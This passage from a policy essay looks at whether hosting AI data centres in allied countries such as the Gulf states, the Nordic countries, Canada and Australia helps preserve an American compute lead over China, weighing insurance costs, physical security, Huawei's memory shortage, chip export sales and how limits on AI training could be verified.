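The insurance assumptions look optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That is a rate of 5%, up from about 0.26% before the war and five times the rate assumed in even the long-war scenario. If 5% is a yearly rate, insuring a 100 MW site worth $3.8 billion would cost $190 million a year, about as much as a four-month delay. Twelve years of premiums would total about $2.3 billion, which is worth about $1.6 billion today at the model's 6% discount rate, or 16% of the roughly $10 billion that a site is worth.

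Prices that high probably won't last for twelve years, and an owner may insure only part of the site. Insurers also offered less cover, so full insurance may not be available at any price. A rich state like the UAE can promise to cover losses itself, but an American company that owns the chips would want that promise in writing. Insurance also pays for new chips but doesn't make up for the lost computing time.

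The delay assumptions look more pessimistic, at least for the first phase of Stargate UAE. Its buildings were finished about ten weeks late, well under the six-month delay in the short-war scenario. But the estimates date from June, before the ceasefire collapsed. Later phases also face disrupted ports and workers who may want extra pay for the danger.

### The Gulf, the Nordic countries, Canada and Australia

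The ratings here are rough judgements from geography and past incidents:

| Region | Missiles and drones | Sabotage | Cable cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | High | Moderate | High, with few sea routes |
| Nordic countries | Low in peacetime, high in a war with Russia | Moderate | Moderate, with land routes to Europe but sea cables to America |
| Canada | Very low | Low to moderate | Low, with land routes to the United States |
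| Australia | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate, with all foreign links under the sea |
| United States | Very low | Moderate | Very low between domestic sites |

Abu Dhabi is about 250 km from the Iranian coast, so Iran can reach it with cheap, short-range weapons. Narvik is less than 500 km from Russia, which has much better missiles than Iran. But an attack on Norway would risk war with all of NATO, so an open strike is unlikely unless a wider war has already begun. In that case, a large data centre near Norway's northern bases could well be a target.

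Covert sabotage is the more likely threat in the Nordic countries. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers for opening a valve at a dam in Bremanger in April 2025. Water flowed out for about four hours without hurting anyone, but many Nordic data centres would depend on similar dams. Damage to undersea cables, such as the 2024 break between Finland and Germany, would disrupt a training run split between sites far more than one run entirely at one site.

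Canada is the best protected of the four. It shares air defence with the United States, and its data can cross the border by land. Its weak point is the long transmission lines from remote dams. In 2014 a man in a light aircraft sabotaged power lines in Quebec and cut off more than 180,000 customers. Distance helps protect Australia, but its links to other countries depend entirely on sea cables that come ashore in only a few places.

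American sites have many of the same weaknesses. The American Security Project says protesters and anti-AI groups have attacked generators and other outdoor equipment with homemade explosives. Of 97 American data-centre markets, 79% face serious risks from flooding, wind, wildfire or other hazards. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, so a site in Finland that vets its staff carefully could be safer from insiders than one in Ohio that doesn't. Building in the United States mainly removes the risks from a foreign host and from regional wars.

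### Whether to spread the chips out

Splitting one gigawatt of capacity across ten 100 MW sites limits the property damage from one successful attack to about $3.8 billion, compared with $38 billion at a single site. If every site has the same yearly chance of destruction, say 5%, the average loss of capacity is the same for ten small sites as for one large one. But spreading out makes losing everything very unlikely, and a smaller site may also be less tempting to attack.

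Distance matters as much as the number of sites. The AWS zones were separate, yet two failed together. Data centres spread across the UAE could also fail together, because all of them would be within range of Iranian attack. Sites in Norway, Canada and Australia are much less likely to be hit in the same war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue similarly for distributing compute among allies.

More sites need more guards, spare parts and air defences. A host country may have enough interceptors for one campus but not for ten. Dividing a training run among many sites also wastes compute, even if no one attacks. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the American government must do to protect privately owned AI sites abroad.

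Storing model weights at more sites increases the risk of theft. If each site has an independent 2% chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one of ten sites is about 18% a year. A developer can still spread its chips widely but keep its newest weights at only a few well-defended sites, using the others for released models and smaller experiments.

Saved copies of a training run are easier to protect than the site itself. A developer can encrypt them, store them on another continent and keep the keys in its home country, because nobody needs to read them unless the main site fails. A fast link can send each copy in minutes. If the developer sends a copy every hour, a missile strike could still destroy billions of dollars of chips, but the developer would lose only about an hour of training progress.

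## Does allied hosting preserve a compute lead over China?

Allied hosting has added little to the American compute lead so far, because the lead comes from chips, not electricity. Nvidia will make about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Hosting could matter more towards 2030, when American companies may own more chips than they can power at home.

### Which runs out first, chips or power?

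A country can run only as many chips as it owns, and only as many as it can power:

*chips running* = the smaller of *chips owned* and *available power* / (*power per chip* × *PUE*)

In December 2025 the Abilene site ran about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Each chip therefore needs roughly 2 kW, including its share of the server and network, or 2.4 kW at a PUE of 1.2. Suppose American companies own 10 million of these chips and allied countries offer 3 GW of power:

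| | Power is short | Chips are short |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 10 million | 10 million |
| Power at American sites | 18 GW | 30 GW |
| Chips running without allied sites | 7.5 million | 10 million |
| Chips running with allied sites | 8.75 million | 10 million |

The allied sites raise the total number of chips in use by a sixth when power is short, because they can power half of the idle chips. If chips are short instead, the sites only move 1.25 million chips from one country to another.

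In *AI Geoeconomics*, a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, Collins and Bronk (2025) argue for building abroad because China has a larger grid and can expand it faster. They think computing capacity in other countries can make up for slow growth in American power supply and help the United States keep its lead. This works only if power is short. Even then, most companies would order fewer chips rather than leave them in a warehouse for long, and chip makers would sell the rest to someone else. Allied sites would therefore partly determine who buys the chips.

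In 2026 chips seem to be a tighter limit than power overall, since the American share of new compute has risen to 78%. Epoch AI reports that memory is so scarce that Nvidia is cutting the amount in next year's flagship chip. But some companies lack power at particular sites, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling power the company's biggest problem.

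By about 2028, American sites could lack enough power for their share of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's 2026 output of 5.9 million chips needs roughly 12 GW of IT power. If 78% of the chips go to American sites, those sites need about 11 GW of supply. American generation for all uses is officially forecast to grow by an average of 14 GW this year. Epoch AI thinks that by 2028 Nvidia could make nearly 100 million H100e a year, more than four times as many as in 2026. Even if each H100e then needs half as much power, new American sites would need about 24 GW that year. The forecast growth in generation for 2027 is only 6 GW. On-site gas and flexible grid connections can cover part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

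If a quarter of the announced capacity comes into use, allied and partner countries might have about 12 GW by 2030 or 2031, compared with perhaps 100 GW in the United States. That would add 12% to the US total if all of it served American developers and none of it took equipment from American sites. With compute doubling every year, 12% is about two months of growth.

### Huawei's memory shortage

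Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Because these are much weaker than Nvidia's, they add up to 0.88 million H100 equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

McGuire reached a similar result a year earlier in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis based on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, its output would be about 4% of Nvidia's. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in the number of Huawei's chips by 2027 would leave its output at less than half of Nvidia's.

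Huawei's main constraint is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of this year's Huawei chips use slower memory, which makes them suited mainly to processing users' prompts and less to generating answers. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei had no other source, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggling supplied ten times as much HBM as Huawei's domestic suppliers, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

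Recent news suggests the shortage is at least this bad. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer makes HBM in volume yet and that the source of Huawei's own supply is unknown. Either the figure of 240,000 is too high or Huawei has found memory elsewhere. Huawei also raised the price of its best new chip by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as Huawei's chip. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

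### Abundant power, inefficient chips

In 2000, China generated a third as much electricity as the United States. By 2024 it generated nearly two and a half times as much, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider more than enough to power every chip China can plausibly make.

Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much power its chips need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has had 81,000 H100e running on 170 MW since August. The comparison with American sites depends on the date, since newer chips do more with each megawatt:

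| Site and date | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, December 2025 | 19,000 | 42 | 450 |
| Abilene, December 2025 | about 230,000 | just over 200 | about 1,100 |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 1 million | 946 | 1,100 (assumed) |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 | 400 |

The Abilene figure is based on 2.3 H100e per GB200. The Colossus 2 figure is based on Abilene's compute per megawatt and may be too low, because Colossus 2 is newer. On that assumption, Colossus 2 has about 13 times Horinger's compute and less than six times its power.

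Abilene's advantage in compute per megawatt was about 2.5 to 1, almost the same as China's advantage in electricity. If both countries used these chips and devoted an equal share of their electricity to AI, they would have about the same amount of compute. The American advantage per megawatt is likely to grow. Epoch AI's projection implies that Horinger's compute per megawatt will fall when a building due to open there in early 2028 starts using Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, which have smaller processors that are easier to manufacture.

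The H100e figures probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, while its specifications imply 76%. Software is also a problem. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

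For now, China has far more electricity than it can use for AI. At Horinger's efficiency, all of Huawei's 2026 chips would need a little under 2 GW of IT power, or about 0.2% of the country's electricity, so another power station would not let Huawei run more chips. The United States could run short of power first and still have many times more compute than China.

### What counts as an aggregate advantage

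The total compute in the United States and allied countries is a reasonable guide to how much AI those countries can use in business, research or the armed forces. It is a much less reliable guide to who can train the best model, because a training run can use only the chips that one developer brings together.

A country's total compute overstates what any one developer can use for training. Blablová and Rahman note that in China, the Huawei chips they counted in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, but dozens of developers shared them, and much of the capacity went to inference. The allied total likewise includes chips that Nebius rents to many customers in Finland and that Microsoft uses to serve Europeans from Portugal, which add nothing to OpenAI's next training run. Much of the world's compute is also used to recommend posts or generate images.

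However, comparing the compute available to single developers does not improve China's position much. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used more compute than all Chinese companies together owned, even counting smuggled chips. If the Chinese government gave one developer every AI chip Huawei makes in 2026, that developer would gain slightly less compute than Colossus 2 probably has.

But 0.88 million H100e is still enough for very large training runs, so China could train a strong model if it concentrates its chips. A lead in total compute lets American developers run more experiments, make more attempts at a successful training run and serve more customers. McGuire thinks China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and algorithms, so the gap in model quality may be much smaller than the gap in compute.

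### Selling chips to China

Chip sales can change the ratio far more than allied hosting can. The table starts from the 2026 estimates and counts each H200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before the GB200, as one H100e. It assumes that Nvidia makes the H200s on top of its other chips, and leaves out other chip makers.

| Scenario | New compute outside China (million H100e) | New compute in China (million H100e) | Ratio |
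|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Nvidia's chips have no power | 20.7 | 0.88 | 24 |
| Allied sites power all of them | 23 | 0.88 | 26 |
| China also receives 600,000 H200s | 23 | 1.48 | 16 |
| China receives 3 million H200s instead | 23 | 3.88 | 6 |

McGuire argued against the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales, calculating that 3 million of the chips would give China more compute in one year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Split among four Chinese companies, the chips would have let each build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest in the world at the time.

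Sales on that scale have not happened, largely because of the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October and then stopped. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $20,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy at most 120,000, so most of the stored chips must come from other quarters or from sales Nvidia has not yet recorded.

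According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most licensed H200s have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. They would need more than 800 MW. China as a whole has plenty of power, but it would have to be available where the chips are.

Chip imports would add to China's total compute for several years before they took much business from Huawei. Huawei needs memory more than customers, since it can raise its prices by up to half and still find buyers. Supporters of chip sales can argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software and deprive Huawei of customers whose feedback would improve its products. Epoch AI agrees that such feedback could help Huawei a lot.

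McGuire suggested that Beijing was refusing an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip mainly to get permission to buy better ones. Beijing then got that permission and still blocked most of the better chips. It may be holding out for even better ones, but the simpler explanation is that it wants to depend less on American technology, even if that slows its progress now. If so, the American lead depends partly on a Chinese policy that could change within a week.

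### China after 2030

Estimates of China's chip progress have changed quickly. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the performance gap between China's best chip and Nvidia's had narrowed from a factor of ten in 2018 to within a factor of three. Epoch AI now puts the gap at about seven and expects it to reach 17.5 in 2027. Part of the difference between these estimates comes from measuring performance with lower-precision numbers, which Nvidia's newest chips handle especially well, but the gap is no longer shrinking.

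Chinese memory production should grow fast. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China has about 18 times as much HBM manufacturing capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times as large as Huawei's, which is a big lead but much smaller than today's. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that Huawei and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will present new research at a leading chip conference in February 2027, but research results are a long way from mass production.

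Huawei also plans to stack two layers of processor, a method it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without the advanced lithography machines that China cannot buy. Huawei has started with phone chips and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030.

Large chips are much harder to stack than small ones because each layer is more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin it. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of small phone processors work, so about half of two-layer stacks would work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of AI processors six times as large would work, and about 1% of their two-layer stacks. Manufacturers can test each layer before joining them, but good layers would still be scarce. Nvidia plans to stack more advanced layers in 2028. However, export controls cover few of the machines that join the layers, and China has long experience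 in packaging chips.

Electricity would become a real Chinese advantage if Huawei solved these problems. At Horinger's efficiency, 15 million H100e would need about 31 GW, only 3% of China's average generation. By then, the United States might be short of power for its own chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the United States, its main allies and India together generate much more electricity than China. Most of it is already in use, but those countries could be a source of extra supply. Since new transmission lines can take most of a decade, allied governments would have to start in the 2020s to have the power ready for the 2030s. Securing that later supply is a stronger reason for allied hosting than any increase in the compute lead in 2026.

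### Who should build, and whether to race

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose coalition of democracies. Its members could pool money as well as electricity, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Spreading out the sites might also reduce opposition, because no single country would carry the whole burden. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the need is "not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout" but for democracies to make more progress relative to others.

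Allied hosting helps preserve a compute lead over China only under certain conditions. If power is the main constraint, allied sites increase total compute and so accelerate the build-out. If chips are the main constraint, moving them from Texas to Finland does not change the balance with China. The US and its allies can improve that balance without adding to total compute only by getting chips that would otherwise have gone to the Gulf or to Chinese customers.

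Advocates of Gulf partnerships can cite speed, money and the risk that China will supply these countries if the United States does not. Collins and Bronk fear a repeat of 5G, when Huawei equipped many of the world's mobile networks before the United States reacted. They think China can compete best in the Gulf and South-East Asia, and propose that the United States and its allies jointly finance data centres and power plants there.

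The 5G comparison looks weak for now, because Huawei had plenty of network equipment to export but has too few AI chips to meet demand even in China. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of any large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and ran. The Gulf's power supply is also smaller than its announcements suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the Gulf states' combined electricity generation at just over 800 TWh in 2023, less than half of India's. At full load, the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would use about a quarter of the UAE's electricity. Chips in the Gulf add to the American lead only while American or allied developers use them.

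Building data centres at home avoids most of the questions about control and security, and it sacrifices no compute as long as chips are the limiting factor. It may also be the quickest way to get more power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU would have room for about 110 GW more data centres if the centres could cut their demand 1% of the time. That is about nine times the 12 GW that allied hosting might provide.

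Relying only on American sites is risky because one country's politics could stop them. Moratoriums have been proposed in Virginia and Georgia, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Some foreign customers also need computing in their own country for legal reasons. A few allied sites would be useful insurance, even if most of the money goes into American ones.

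Some allies would prefer capacity they own and control. That capacity would keep public services and military systems running if Washington restricted access, and a second group of capable developers would make democracies less dependent on a few American companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that groups without the United States would either lack the scale to compete with China or depend on undemocratic partners.

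The point about scale is doubtful, at least if it means chips. With chips like Abilene's, the 1.4 GW campus planned at Fouju in France would have roughly 1.3 million H100 equivalents, about one and a half times Huawei's entire 2026 output. A more serious drawback is that the chips would still be American designs, so independence would last only as long as the supply did. While chips are scarce, any that Mistral gets are also unavailable to larger American developers. Independent capacity therefore adds to the democracies' total but may reduce what the leading developer can use.

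Critics of an AI race reject the goal of preserving a compute lead. They argue that more compute brings dangerous capabilities sooner, that each side's expansion gives the other a reason to expand, and that companies and host governments that have spent billions on data centres will lobby against limits. On this view, the more allied hosting relieves the power shortage, the more harm it does, because the shortage would otherwise have slowed development.

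Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue the opposite, that a clear lead should allow more caution because a tight race puts pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. They add that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl. These are good reasons not to let China overtake, but weaker reasons to extend a lead that is already so large. A 26-fold advantage in new compute should leave room for caution, yet American developers still hurry, largely because they compete with each other for customers. A bigger lead would make AI safer only if governments or companies used some of it to slow down.

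It is unclear how much China reacts to American expansion. Its government has put more than $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014, and much of that effort began years before the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022. But its reluctance to import H200s suggests American controls have made it more determined to become self-sufficient.

### Checking limits on AI at dispersed sites

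If governments ever agreed to limit AI training, they would have to check that everyone complied. Large sites are easy to find. Analysts at Epoch AI have followed Horinger building by building from satellite images, using water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars and the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in the pictures. They can tell roughly when a building started running and how much power it has, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. A limit on training would therefore need inspectors on site or reliable records.

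Spreading the chips across more sites makes inspecting them much more work. A hundred gigawatts could be split into 100 sites of 1 GW or 2,000 sites of 50 MW. If a team can inspect one site a week, visiting each site once a year would take two teams for the large sites and 40 for the small ones.

Inspectors would have to check the small sites too. At 40% of its rated speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for model weights, in about 18 days. A 50 MW site with chips like Abilene's would need less than four weeks, and most of the allied projects running or under construction are close to that size or larger. With low-communication training, a developer could also split a forbidden run among several hosts so that each saw only a permitted part.

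Allied hosting can also make limits on training more credible. China would have little reason to trust American officials' reports about sites in Texas, but Norway could invite American and Chinese inspectors to Narvik. A host government can make inspections a condition of the grid connection, and it can order a pause even when Washington doesn't want one. Inspectors could add up one developer's computing across several countries using customer checks like those behind the November export rule that Morrison Foerster describes.

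An agreement would also have to settle whose limit a hosted chip counts towards. If it counted chips by location, American companies could stay under the American limit by moving chips to a country that hadn't signed. Counting them by owner would assign Narvik's chips to Britain, because Nscale owns them, even though Microsoft uses them. Counting them by user would fit the purpose best, but it would depend entirely on companies keeping honest customer records, because satellites and chip counts can't show who uses a chip.
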